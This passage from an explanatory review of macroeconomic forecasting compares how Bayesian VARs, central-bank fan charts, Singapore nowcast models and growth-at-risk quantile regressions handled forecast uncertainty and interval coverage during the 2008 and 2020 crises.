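| 50% ($\rho = 0.5$) | 10.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% ($\rho = 0.8$) | 16.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% ($\rho = 0.9$) | 18.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 |

If shocks shrink by half each month, a model that dropped the pandemic data has nearly correct intervals for monthly changes by December. If they shrink by only 10% a month, its intervals in December are a tenth as wide as they should be.

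The method also requires the researcher to specify when the abnormal period began, which was easy in 2020 but would have been harder in 2007. It applies one factor to all variables, so intervals for inflation widen in the same proportion as those for employment, although inflation reacted little at first. Carriero and colleagues tested a similar common factor without fixing its dates in advance. It was almost inactive before the pandemic, became active from March to June 2020, and made some forecasts slightly less accurate than separate factors for each variable did.

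*Pandemic Priors* offers a compromise between keeping the data and dropping them. It adds a separate constant to the VAR for each pandemic month, with a prior that controls how much of that month's movement the constant can absorb. A loose prior amounts to dropping the months because the constants absorb nearly everything, while a tight prior keeps the constants near zero, so the months count almost as ordinary data.

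### Why drifting volatility keeps intervals wide

A model with stochastic volatility needs no dates, because it estimates the size of shocks in every month. Carriero and colleagues use a common version in which the logarithm of each variable's shock variance, $\lambda_t$, follows a random walk:

$$\log \lambda_t = \log \lambda_{t-1} + e_t$$

The best forecast of the log variance for any future month is therefore the current estimate. After a month of very large shocks, the model forecasts that shocks will stay large.

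Lenza and Primiceri had the opposite worry, that a model that learns from past data how fast volatility changes might not raise it enough when shocks suddenly become 70 times as large. In Carriero and colleagues' estimates for payroll employment, however, volatility rose steeply in the spring of 2020 and was still far above normal in the autumn.

Their solution is to split the size of a shock into lasting and temporary parts. For a single variable, leaving out its links with the others, the shock is

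$$v_t = \sqrt{\lambda_t}\; o_t\, q_t\, \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ drifts as before, while $o_t$ and $q_t$ are drawn again every month. The outlier state $o_t$ is usually 1 but occasionally takes a value between 2 and 20. $q_t$ gives the shocks fat tails, meaning that moderately large shocks are more common than under a normal distribution. Together, $q_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ follow Student's $t$ distribution, which has fatter tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, a shock at least four times the scale of the distribution occurs about one month in 36, compared with about one month in 16,000 under a normal distribution.

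Suppose shocks to employment growth normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the model estimates that the standard deviation was 72 times as large in April. If all of the increase is in $\lambda_t$, the standard deviation for May is 14.4 points. If $\lambda_t$ instead accounts for a factor of 4 and $o_t$ for a factor of 18, the standard deviation for May is only 0.8 points, apart from the small chance of another outlier. Both versions give April the same tiny weight in estimating the coefficients.

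Macroeconomic data had outliers before 2020. In the version of the model with outlier states but no fat tails, the estimated probability of an outlier in personal income is 3.2% a month, or about one every two and a half years. For housing starts, it is about one every 25 years. When the model allows for fat tails, half of the 16 variables have tails as fat as those of a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

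Carriero and colleagues test the alternative of treating extreme values as missing. They discard any value whose distance from the variable's median is more than five times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. The model then estimates the missing values from the remaining data. Unlike the other treatments, this changes both the starting point of the forecast and the coefficients.

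### Interval widths in 2020

In Carriero and colleagues' forecasts from April 2020, the 68% interval for annualized payroll growth widened to at least 100 percentage points a year ahead when the model held variances constant. With plain stochastic volatility, the intervals that spring were typically even wider.

The scales of their charts give a rough idea of the improvement. The payroll forecasts from the three outlier-adjusted models fit on a scale of −60% to 40%, while the chart that includes the constant-variance and plain stochastic volatility models runs from −200% to 100%. For real income, the scales are −100% to 300% and −400% to 400%, respectively.

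The corrections to the intervals had little effect on the point forecasts. With outlier states and fat tails, the median forecast of payroll growth for May was −20.1%, about two points lower than with plain stochastic volatility. Employment rose that month, so both forecasts had the wrong sign.

In the model with outlier states and fat tails, the lasting part of payroll volatility rose up to eightfold during 2020. Treating the extreme values as missing kept the rise below fivefold and usually narrowed the intervals further, but the unemployment intervals were wider in September and December. Adding a separate constant for every pandemic month, with a very loose prior, produced the narrowest intervals.

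A narrower interval is not necessarily better. Carriero and colleagues call their preferred model's interval widths more reasonable but describe this as a subjective assessment. To test it, they compare the models' log scores.

### Which treatment scored best?

The table shows each model's total log score for forecasts one month ahead, minus the score of the plain stochastic volatility model. A positive number means the model assigned a higher density to the actual outcomes than plain stochastic volatility did. A difference of 2.3 points corresponds to a density ten times as high.

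| Period | Outlier states | Fat tails | Both | Missing values | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 33 | 10 | 8 | 17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −52 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 30 | 14 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | 233 | 193 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |

Plain stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. Models that assign some probability to extreme shocks fit slightly worse whenever no such shock occurs. The model with outlier states lost only 10 points over those 23 years and gained three times as much in 2008–2014, so the pandemic is not the only evidence for it.

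The missing-data treatment was nearly the best in the calm period, but in both crises only constant variance did worse. It removes extreme values from the past but gives too little probability to new ones, and it repeats this error when several extreme months follow each other, as in 2020. Lenza and Primiceri saw this weakness in dropping the data, and here it appears in scores against actual outcomes.

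Log scores depend heavily on the tails of the distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to the tails, and it shows smaller differences and a partly different ranking. Carriero and colleagues used the CRPS to judge forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, before the pandemic. The next table gives the results for payroll employment as ratios to the CRPS of plain stochastic volatility, so values below 1 are better.

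| Model | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Outlier states | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Fat tails | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Outlier states and fat tails | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Missing values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Across all 16 variables, the model with both corrections was about as accurate as plain stochastic volatility at short horizons, up to 6% better at one year and up to 15% better at two years. Point forecasts hardly differed. So a model built to cope with extreme months did no worse over the four decades before them, though the test used revised data.

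More surprisingly, constant variance gave the best density forecasts of employment two years ahead, probably because of how a random walk for log volatility behaves over long horizons. If $e_t$ has a variance of 0.05, uncertainty about volatility multiplies the expected shock variance 24 months ahead by $e^{0.05 \times 24/2} = 1.82$. This makes the standard deviation 35% larger, even if nothing unusual has happened. With a variance of 0.02, the increase is only 13%. Fat tails can reduce the estimated variance of $e_t$ by absorbing moderately large shocks that would otherwise look like changes in $\lambda_t$. Outlier states are too rare to do this for smaller shocks, which would explain why adding only outlier states brought no gain at two years.

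### Later models, scored crisis by crisis

Huber and Koop's model lets the variance of shocks jump as well as drift. They evaluated its forecasts from 1977 to early 2022 and found that its advantage over a large VAR with stochastic volatility came mostly from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In quiet periods, only the smallest version of the model, with four variables, beat that benchmark.

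The full-sample estimates sort the shocks into four groups. One accounts for most quarters, and a more volatile one appears in the early 1970s, around 1980 and in the financial crisis. The other two appear only in the pandemic, so a forecaster at the start of 2020 could not have estimated them. The benefits of allowing jumps varied by variable. In the seven-variable version, jumps raised the average log score for unemployment one quarter ahead by 1.24 points but lowered it for GDP growth by 0.24.

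Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, compared several treatments of extreme observations, including Lenza and Primiceri's, using quarterly US data. In his models, changes in volatility are common to all variables. The table shows RMSEs, in percent, for forecasts made during the pandemic by models with 6 and 20 variables.

| Model | GDP, one quarter ahead, 6 variables | GDP, one quarter ahead, 20 variables | Employment, one year ahead, 6 variables | Employment, one year ahead, 20 variables |
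|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 9.4 | 6.2 | 30.2 | 6.1 |
| Fat tails | 5.7 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Drifting volatility | 5.7 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Both | 6.0 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Lenza and Primiceri's model | 6.4 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| No change | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the small model, every correction did much better than none, but which correction was used mattered less than how many variables the model had. Predicting no change in GDP still beat every model one quarter ahead. With at most nine quarters of outcomes, the small differences between corrections mean little, and Hartwig calls the exercise suggestive.

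He also found that extreme data can affect a Bayesian VAR through its prior. The standard prior for a variable's coefficients depends on how volatile that variable has been. By early 2022, the pandemic had raised the volatility estimate for employment to 6.5 times its old value, which made the prior about 42 times tighter. This pulled the estimated links between employment and other variables, including prices, towards zero. Downweighting the pandemic months in the main estimation does not prevent this, because researchers usually set the prior in a separate step.

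Hartwig's remedy is to base the prior on the median size of the errors, which a few extreme quarters barely affect. In the 20-variable models with corrected shocks, this reduced the RMSE of year-ahead inflation forecasts from 2.4–2.9 points to 1.6–2.1. It made employment forecasts somewhat worse, because the tighter prior it replaced had limited how far the collapse carried forward.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) explicitly separates the two crises. Its model of 20 quarterly US variables has three common factors, which broadly represent real activity, prices and financial conditions. Each factor and each variable has its own volatility, which drifts over time. Volatility can also change the point forecast. In the paper's estimates, expected growth in industrial production is lower when shocks to it are larger.

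They tested one version with factors that persist from quarter to quarter and another with factors that do not. The table shows the percentage reduction in squared forecast errors one quarter ahead, relative to a VAR with plain stochastic volatility. A negative number means larger errors. Normal times are the other quarters since 2000.

| Variable | Persistent factors, normal times | Persistent factors, 2008–09 | Persistent factors, 2020–21 | Non-persistent factors, normal times | Non-persistent factors, 2008–09 | Non-persistent factors, 2020–21 |
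|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 6 | −14 | −12 | −6 | −119 | 6 |
| Industrial production | −23 | 0 | −25 | −62 | −88 | 9 |
| Employment | 4 | 4 | −12 | −18 | −115 | −11 |
| Housing starts | 6 | 34 | −29 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Consumer prices | −8 | 6 | 30 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Fed's policy interest rate | −36 | 52 | 46 | −54 | 46 | 58 |
| Variables improved, out of 20 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

With persistent factors, the model improved forecasts for 14 variables in the financial crisis but only 9 in the pandemic. Without persistence, the counts were reversed. This fits the two recessions, because the 2008–09 slump continued from one quarter to the next, whereas output rebounded in the third quarter of 2020.

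These are errors in point forecasts, so they are little evidence of how wide intervals should be. Hiraki and colleagues also chart log scores for eight variables, mainly prices and interest rates. In 2008, most of their models at first scored worse than the benchmark, then better within a few quarters. But the benchmark has no outlier correction, so the comparison cannot show whether common factors work better than the simpler remedies.

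### Is the spike temporary?

With hindsight, the evidence favours treating the pandemic mainly as a temporary spike. When Hartwig allowed both fat tails and drifting volatility, the volatility estimate stayed almost flat through the pandemic. In the six-variable model, the odds in favour of adding fat tails to drifting volatility rose from about 6 to 1 with pre-pandemic data to about 3,700 to 1 with data up to early 2022. The evidence still strongly supported including drifting volatility, but mostly because of other periods.

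The answer depends on the model, even with two years of extra data. Hartwig found that volatility in the six-variable version of Lenza and Primiceri's model declined slowly after the spring of 2020, which left extremely wide intervals. In the 20-variable version, volatility fell almost immediately because many of the added series had quickly returned to normal.

A forecaster at the end of April 2020 had none of this evidence. Suppose monthly shocks normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and after a spike they are equally likely to return to normal or stay five times as large. The next table shows how the forecast changes if each following error is 0.2 points.

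| Ordinary months since the spike | Probability that shocks are still large | Forecast standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.27 |

A single error of 1 point would be enough to show that shocks are still large, since it is more than 30,000 times as likely if they are. It takes several small errors to show that volatility has fallen, because small errors also occur when volatility is high. With quarterly data, three observations take nine months. Until then, the width of the interval depends mostly on the forecaster's prior belief about how long the disturbance will last.

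## How often did forecast intervals contain the outcome in a crisis?

Over long periods, some published forecast intervals have contained about as many outcomes as they should have. In crises, outcomes often fell far outside them.

### The Federal Reserve's ranges

Since late 2007, the Fed's interest-rate committee has published its projections with a measure of how wrong past forecasts were. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. They collect 20 years of forecasts from six sources: the committee, the Fed Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the president's administration, and the Blue Chip and Philadelphia Fed surveys. They calculate each source's RMSE at each horizon, then average across sources. The published range is the committee's median projection plus or minus this average.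 If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the range should contain about 68% of outcomes, which they round to 70%.

For example, the average RMSE for unemployment a year ahead was 0.8 percentage points between 1996 and 2015, so a projection of 5% has a range of 4.2% to 5.8%. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer past errors to the committee members' own estimates of uncertainty partly because psychologists have found that people, including experts, tend to underestimate uncertainty.

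Between 1996 and 2015, coverage was 63% to 78% for GDP growth, depending on the horizon, and 73% to 85% for unemployment. For the committee's own projections since late 2007, it was 72% for growth and 78% for unemployment. These are good results for a period that includes the financial crisis, but Reifschneider and Tulip used ranges calculated with hindsight, from errors in the same 20 years. Readers in 2007 had much narrower ranges, based on the preceding, calmer two decades.

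Forecast intervals based on calm years can fail badly in a crisis. The New York Fed's growth forecast for 2008 missed by 5.9 points, but its 70% interval was plus or minus 1.3 points. Including the crisis year in the calculation would not have widened the interval enough. If a 20-year window contained 19 years with an RMSE of 1.3 and one error of 5.9, the overall RMSE would be 1.8. An interval of plus or minus 1.8 points would contain about 84% of outcomes in ordinary years, more than intended, and would still miss the crisis outcome by about 4 points.

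In February 2020, professional forecasters underpredicted second-quarter unemployment by 9.6 percentage points. The Fed's forecast ranges apply only to the fourth quarter of each year, so none covered the second quarter, but even the widest range for unemployment, three years ahead, extended about 2 percentage points on each side of the forecast.

The Fed kept the method after the financial crisis, and the ranges widened as the large errors entered the 20-year window. If the rule stays the same, the errors for 2008 will drop out in 2029. The committee also planned to chart the ranges around its projections. In 2019 the charts appeared in the minutes, three weeks after the projections, according to Money and Banking's *Communicating Monetary Policy Uncertainty*. As of 2026, Fed Board staff still used past errors for some of their own intervals.

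Committee members also state whether they consider uncertainty higher than usual. In well over half of the reports that Reifschneider and Tulip reviewed, most members said it was. Readers can take these answers as a warning, but the answers do not change the width of the ranges.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

A fan chart surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that spread out over the horizon. The Bank of England's fans are two-piece normal distributions, which join halves of two normal distributions at the most likely value:

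$$f(y) = \begin{cases} A\exp\left[-\dfrac{(1+\gamma)(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] & \text{if } y > \mu \\[2ex] A\exp\left[-\dfrac{(1-\gamma)(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] & \text{if } y \le \mu \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is the most likely value, $\sigma$ sets the width, $\gamma$ sets the skew, and $A$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 0, the distribution is normal. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the lower side is wider, and 63% of the probability is below the most likely value. The Bank chose these numbers using past forecast errors and judgement, according to *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025).

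They tested the fans on data from 2004 to early 2025. For each outcome, they calculated the fan's probability of a value at least that low. If the fans are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 90% of them are between 0.05 and 0.95. The inflation fans passed a joint test across all horizons. The GDP fans passed when the test gave more weight to short horizons but failed when it gave more weight to long ones.

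These tests give a pass or a fail rather than a coverage percentage, and Aikman and colleagues do not score the crises separately. In the worst quarter of the financial crisis, UK output was 5.8% lower than a year earlier, which was probably outside the range of the fan chart published a year before. In the worst quarter of 2020, it was 21.7% lower than a year earlier, which was almost certainly outside the range.

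In May 2020, at the height of the pandemic, the Bank of England replaced its central projection and fan chart with a single "illustrative scenario", as Taylor (2026), a member of its rate-setting committee, recalls in *Central reservations*. Any calculation of how often the Bank's forecast intervals contained the outcome therefore leaves out the forecast made when uncertainty was greatest.

Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it abandon its fan charts. By then the charts had become increasingly wide, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. The Bank accepted all his recommendations, as MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts* reports, and adopted a scenario-based approach in 2025. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* for February 2026 still had a central projection,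 followed by a section on risks, but the April report had three scenarios and no central forecast.

Scenarios without probabilities cannot be checked for coverage. Taylor acknowledges that such scenarios cannot replace a probability distribution, and he defends fan charts as an honest reminder that point forecasts are fragile. He blames the charts' poor reputation mainly on how the Bank chose the central forecast and the skew.

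The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses whether forecasts were accurate and unbiased and made good use of the available information. It finds that both the Bank's forecasts and its benchmark models have become less accurate since 2020. All three criteria apply to point forecasts, so they cannot show whether the Bank's intervals were wide enough.

### Singapore's GDP before, during and after the pandemic

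Central banks' intervals combine models, past errors and judgement. The doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) instead compares intervals that nine models produced by the same automatic procedure. The data cover Singapore from the first quarter of 1990 to the second quarter of 2023 and include 63 predictors. Attolico nowcast quarterly GDP growth for the last 26 quarters, starting in 2017. Each quarter, he used the latest 12 quarters of past data to choose every model's settings, then refitted the model.

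The intervals come from a block bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Divide the past into segments at known shocks, such as the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2020.
2. Within each segment, draw runs of four consecutive quarters at random, with replacement, until the new segment is about as long as the original. Using whole years preserves seasonal patterns.
3. Join the segments into an artificial history, refit the model to it and make a nowcast.
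4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the nowcasts to the 97.5% quantile.

The table shows each model's RMSE and average interval width, in percentage points. Judging by the averages, the periods cover 12 quarters before the pandemic, 4 during it and 10 after it. Principal component regression predicts GDP from a few common factors. Partial least squares does the same but chooses factors closely related to GDP. The recurrent network is a neural network that carries information forward from earlier quarters.

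| Family | Model | RMSE before | RMSE during | RMSE after | Width before | Width during | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | Lasso | 0.63 | 5.10 | 1.43 | 1.28 | 5.46 | 1.79 |
| | Ridge | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.93 | 3.51 | 1.81 |
| | Elastic net | 0.77 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 0.92 | 3.54 | 1.37 |
| Factor methods | Principal components | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.44 | 4.82 | 1.95 |
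| | Partial least squares | 0.76 | 2.30 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 4.92 | 2.21 |
| Trees | Random forest | 0.98 | 5.83 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 2.23 | 5.63 |
| | Boosted trees | 0.86 | 5.99 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.14 | 2.30 |
| Neural networks | Standard network | 0.88 | 6.46 | 1.76 | 1.58 | 6.30 | 2.82 |
| | Recurrent network | 0.64 | 5.45 | 1.30 | 1.99 | 3.26 | 2.87 |

Over all 26 quarters, every model was more accurate than a random walk, an autoregression and a dynamic factor model. The elastic net was the most accurate, with an RMSE of 1.29. Principal component regression was the best model during the pandemic and the worst after it. The nowcasts may look better than they would have been in real time, because some of the most influential predictors, such as companies' gross operating surplus and employees' pay, are components of GDP that statisticians may not publish before GDP itself.

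Attolico describes coverage only in words, based on charts, and reports no percentages. During extreme swings, GDP growth was often outside the intervals of the penalised regressions but often inside the wide intervals of the standard neural network. The random forest's intervals sometimes contained neither the outcome nor the model's own nowcast, even when they were widest.

As a rough check, if errors are normally distributed around zero, the width of a correct 95% interval is about 3.9 times the RMSE. Of the 27 combinations of model and period in the table, only principal component regression during the pandemic meets this standard. Before the pandemic, the intervals had 30% to 80% of the necessary width. During the pandemic, those of the two tree methods had about 10%. An interval with half the necessary width contains about 67% of outcomes, and one with a tenth contains about 16%.

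The intervals were too narrow, probably mainly because the bootstrap measures only how much the nowcast changes when the model is refitted to different versions of the past data. It adds no random shock for the coming quarter. Such shocks would cause errors even in a perfectly estimated model, so the intervals would be too narrow in calm periods too.

### Why the random forest's intervals widened late

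The random forest's intervals were two and a half times as wide after the pandemic as during it, although its RMSE had fallen by two thirds. Attolico suggests that the model is too sensitive to extreme observations. The bootstrap can explain why the intervals widened late.

In early 2020 the data contained no collapse as deep as the one under way, so none of the artificial histories did either. Every forest averaged similar past quarters and produced a similar nowcast, which kept the interval narrow.

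By 2022 the data included the collapse and rebound, but some artificial histories repeated them and others left them out. The segment for 2020–21 had eight quarters, or two blocks of four. If the blocks do not overlap, about 25% of the histories omit 2020, 50% include it once and 25% include it twice. Suppose the model groups the present quarter with two ordinary quarters of 1% growth and a rebound quarter of 9%. The nowcast is 1% if the history omits the rebound, 3.7% if it includes it once and 5% if it includes it twice. The 95% interval is then 4 percentage points wide, even if the present quarter is ordinary.

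Linear models react sooner because they multiply the current indicators by coefficients. If a coefficient varies between 0.9 and 1.1 across the artificial histories, the nowcasts differ by up to 0.2 points when the indicator is 1 and by up to 2 points when it is −10. All five linear models and both neural networks in the study had their widest intervals during the pandemic, while both tree methods had theirs afterwards.

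After the pandemic, the forest's intervals were about three quarters as wide as its errors required, and every other model's intervals fell further short.

### Why the misses cluster

Thirty years contain 120 quarters, so a correct 90% forecast interval should miss the outcome about 12 times. If it missed in all six quarters of the 2007–09 recession, the first three quarters of 2020 and three other quarters, its coverage would be exactly 90% even though it failed throughout both crises. If a correct interval's misses were independent, the probability of missing all six quarters of the 2007–09 recession would be one in a million.

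Forecast errors in a crisis are not independent, because one shock affects many forecasts. Forecasts made before Lehman's collapse for each of the next four quarters all left out that event. Intervals based on past errors then stay narrow until the new errors enter the calculation. Forecasters also tend to make similar errors. Reifschneider and Tulip found correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the errors of their sources, so six sources provide little more evidence than one.

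The clustering of forecast errors also makes coverage hard to test. Five quarters ahead, the Fed-style ranges for unemployment contained 85% of outcomes instead of the expected 68%. Reifschneider and Tulip simulated errors with realistic correlations, and a gap at least this large arose by chance in about one in ten simulations. The Bank of England's fan charts for inflation passed their coverage test even though inflation in late 2022 was more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021.

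Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, call their Bayesian VAR well calibrated at horizons of 12 and 24 months. But a model can be well calibrated over a whole test period and still have intervals that often miss the outcome in a crisis.

Forecast intervals can miss most outcomes when only crisis years are counted, as the Asian Development Bank's errors for six ASEAN countries in Ambashi's study show. The bank published point forecasts, so the intervals here are hypothetical. A range of plus or minus 3 points would have contained only 2 of the 18 outcomes in 1998, 2009 and 2020, those for Indonesia and Viet Nam in 2009. Plus or minus 5 points would have contained 4.

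### Wide enough for a crisis, narrow enough to be useful

A symmetric interval around a forecast of 1% UK growth would have to extend to growth of almost 24% to include the fall of 21.7% in 2020. Such an interval would be useless in an ordinary year. Aikman and colleagues therefore also consider sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast's probabilities are, when they compare forecasts that have good coverage.

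The next table illustrates the trade-off for 120 quarters that include three crises of four quarters each. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points in calm quarters and 3 points in crises. For a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better.

| Type of interval | Average width | Coverage, calm | Coverage, crisis | Coverage, overall | Average score |
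|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, correct for calm quarters | 2.0 | 90% | 26% | 84% | 5.5 |
| Constant, correct overall | 2.5 | 96% | 33% | 90% | 5.3 |
| Constant, correct for crises | 9.9 | 100% | 90% | 99% | 10.1 |
| Variable, one quarter late | 2.8 | 90% | 74% | 89% | 4.2 |
| Variable, without delay | 2.8 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.5 |

The constant-width interval with the right overall coverage is too wide in calm quarters and contains only a third of crisis outcomes. Making it wide enough for crises nearly doubles the average score (lower is better), because the interval is then almost 10 points wide in every calm quarter.

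An interval that widens and narrows one quarter late does better than any constant interval, although it is only slightly wider on average than the constant interval with 90% coverage. Even with just a one-quarter delay, it misses about 75% of outcomes in the first quarter of a crisis. Models with outlier-adjusted volatility can widen their intervals this way after a large error, while growth-at-risk models are designed to widen them beforehand.

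## Do financial conditions warn of a fall in output before it happens?

Growth-at-risk models estimate how low output growth could fall, given how tight financial conditions are today. They are designed to lower the bottom of a forecast interval before output falls, whereas most models with stochastic volatility widen the interval only after a large error. The signals method for currency crises was also designed to give early warning, but it estimated the probability of a crisis rather than a range for growth. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) presents the best-known growth-at-risk model and applies it to US data from 1973 to 2015.

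### How growth-at-risk works

The model starts with each quarter's GDP growth and an index of financial conditions. Adrian and colleagues use the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, a weighted average of 105 measures of money markets, bond and stock markets, and banking. Each measure is scaled by its own average and standard deviation. A positive value of the index means credit is harder to get, or markets are more strained, than usual.

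The second step is quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits one line through the average outcome, while a quantile regression fits a separate line for each quantile. For the quantile $\tau$, it chooses the coefficients $\beta_\tau$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\tau\max(y_{t+h}-x_t\beta_\tau,\,0)+(1-\tau)\max(x_t\beta_\tau-y_{t+h},\,0)\Big]$$

Here $y_{t+h}$ is average annualized growth over the next $h$ quarters, and $x_t$ contains a constant, current growth and the index. Each term is the same quantile score used to judge forecasts, but here it is used to fit the model. About one outcome in twenty therefore lies below the fitted line for the 5% quantile.

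Suppose the fitted lines for next quarter's growth are

$$Q_{5\%} = -2 + 0.3g - 2.5F, \qquad Q_{95\%} = 6.5 + 0.3g - 0.2F$$

where $g$ is current growth and $F$ is the financial index. With growth of 2% and average financial conditions ($F=0$), the 90% forecast interval runs from −1.4% to 7.1%. If the index rises to 2 while growth stays the same, the interval runs from −6.4% to 6.7%. It is 4.6 points wider, and all of the widening is at the bottom.

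A few separate quantiles do not give the probability of every outcome. In the third step, Adrian and colleagues therefore find the skewed $t$ distribution whose 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles are closest to the estimated ones. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, its density is

$$f(y)=\frac{2}{\sigma}\,t_{\nu}(z)\;T_{\nu+1}\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}}\right)$$

where $t_\nu$ is the density of Student's $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and $T_{\nu+1}$ is a cumulative $t$ distribution. The location is $\mu$, the width is $\sigma$, and a low $\nu$ means fat tails. If $\alpha$ is 0, the last factor is always one half and the distribution is symmetric. A negative $\alpha$ moves probability into the lower tail. From the fitted curve a forecaster can read off growth-at-risk, the probability of a fall in output, and the expected shortfall, which is average growth across the worst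 5% of outcomes.

### What the US data showed

The low quantiles of US growth fell steeply when financial conditions tightened, while the high quantiles barely moved. The slopes on the financial index differed significantly across quantiles, but those on current growth did not. Current growth therefore helped to predict the middle of the distribution but added little to predictions of its lower tail. Adrian and colleagues also tried single financial variables in place of the index. The quantiles responded most to the index, then to share-price volatility, then to the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates), and least to the credit spread.

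For the out-of-sample test, they fitted the model to data up to the end of 1992 and forecast growth one and four quarters ahead, then repeated this with one more quarter of data each time until the end of 2015. The quantiles were nearly identical to those from the full sample, even though the data used to forecast 2008 contained no crisis of that size. The density forecasts often scored better than those from a model with growth alone, and rarely worse. They were well calibrated in the lower tail but less so in the middle of the distribution.

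This is good evidence that the relationship was stable, but weaker evidence that financial conditions give early warning. A quantile can be the same in both exercises and still fall only when output does. The test also used revised data, because old vintages of the financial index exist only for recent years. In 92 quarters, four or five outcomes should fall below a correct 5% quantile, which is very few for judging calibration in the tail.

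### Symmetric distributions can produce the same pattern

*Vulnerable Growth* associates recessions with left-skewed distributions of growth. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, reply that a symmetric distribution gives the same result if its mean falls as its variance rises. The table shows this for two normal distributions of growth, in percent.

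| Financial conditions | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tight | 0.5 | 2.4 | −3.4 | 4.4 |

The quantiles are the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. The lower mean reduces both by 1.5 points. The larger standard deviation lowers the bottom quantile by another 1.5 points and raises the top one by 1.5 points, so the bottom quantile falls by 3 points and the top one doesn't change.

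Growth can still look skewed in the historical record even when the forecast for every quarter is symmetric. If conditions were tight 15% of the time in this example, growth across all quarters would have a skewness of about −0.4.

Adrian and colleagues had found much the same when, as a check, they estimated a normal distribution whose mean and log variance both depended on growth and financial conditions. It reproduced the steady upper quantile and the volatile lower one. In their main model, too, most of the change over time came from the location and width of the distribution. The two papers therefore agree on the pattern and mostly on its cause, but differ on whether forecasters need a special method to capture it.

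Carriero and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian VAR with stochastic volatility that included the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions. Its one-quarter-ahead forecast distributions are symmetric by design. In real-time data from 1985 to 2018, the VAR and quantile regression forecast the 5% quantile and the expected shortfall with similar accuracy, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Financial conditions still mattered in the VAR, because when the index was left out, the lower tail fell at quite different times.

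The asymmetry between the tails was weaker out of sample. In quantile-regression forecasts a year ahead, expected shortfall varied 1.5 times as much as the equivalent measure for the upper tail when the model was fitted to all the data, but only 1.2 times as much in real-time forecasts. One quarter ahead, the real-time ratio was 0.8, so the upper tail varied more. Part of the difference arises because the real-time forecasts start in 1985 and miss the deep recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s.

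Quantile regression also has trouble with short samples. Carriero and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the statistical literature, under which ordinary quantile regression is unreliable for extreme quantiles unless

$$\frac{\tau T}{k} > 15 \text{ to } 20$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of coefficients. With about 40 years of quarterly data, a 5% quantile and three coefficients, the ratio is about 2.7. Reaching even 15 would take 900 quarters, or 225 years.

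Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately, so the estimated lines can cross. In one of their versions, the 95% quantile twice dropped below the 75% quantile. When they replaced the Chicago index with a measure of financial turbulence, the expected shortfall from quantile regression fell below −30% in the worst quarter-ahead forecast and to about −40% in the worst year-ahead one. The VAR's estimates changed little, probably because it uses prior distributions and estimates each coefficient from every observation.

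### The challenge: do financial variables add anything?

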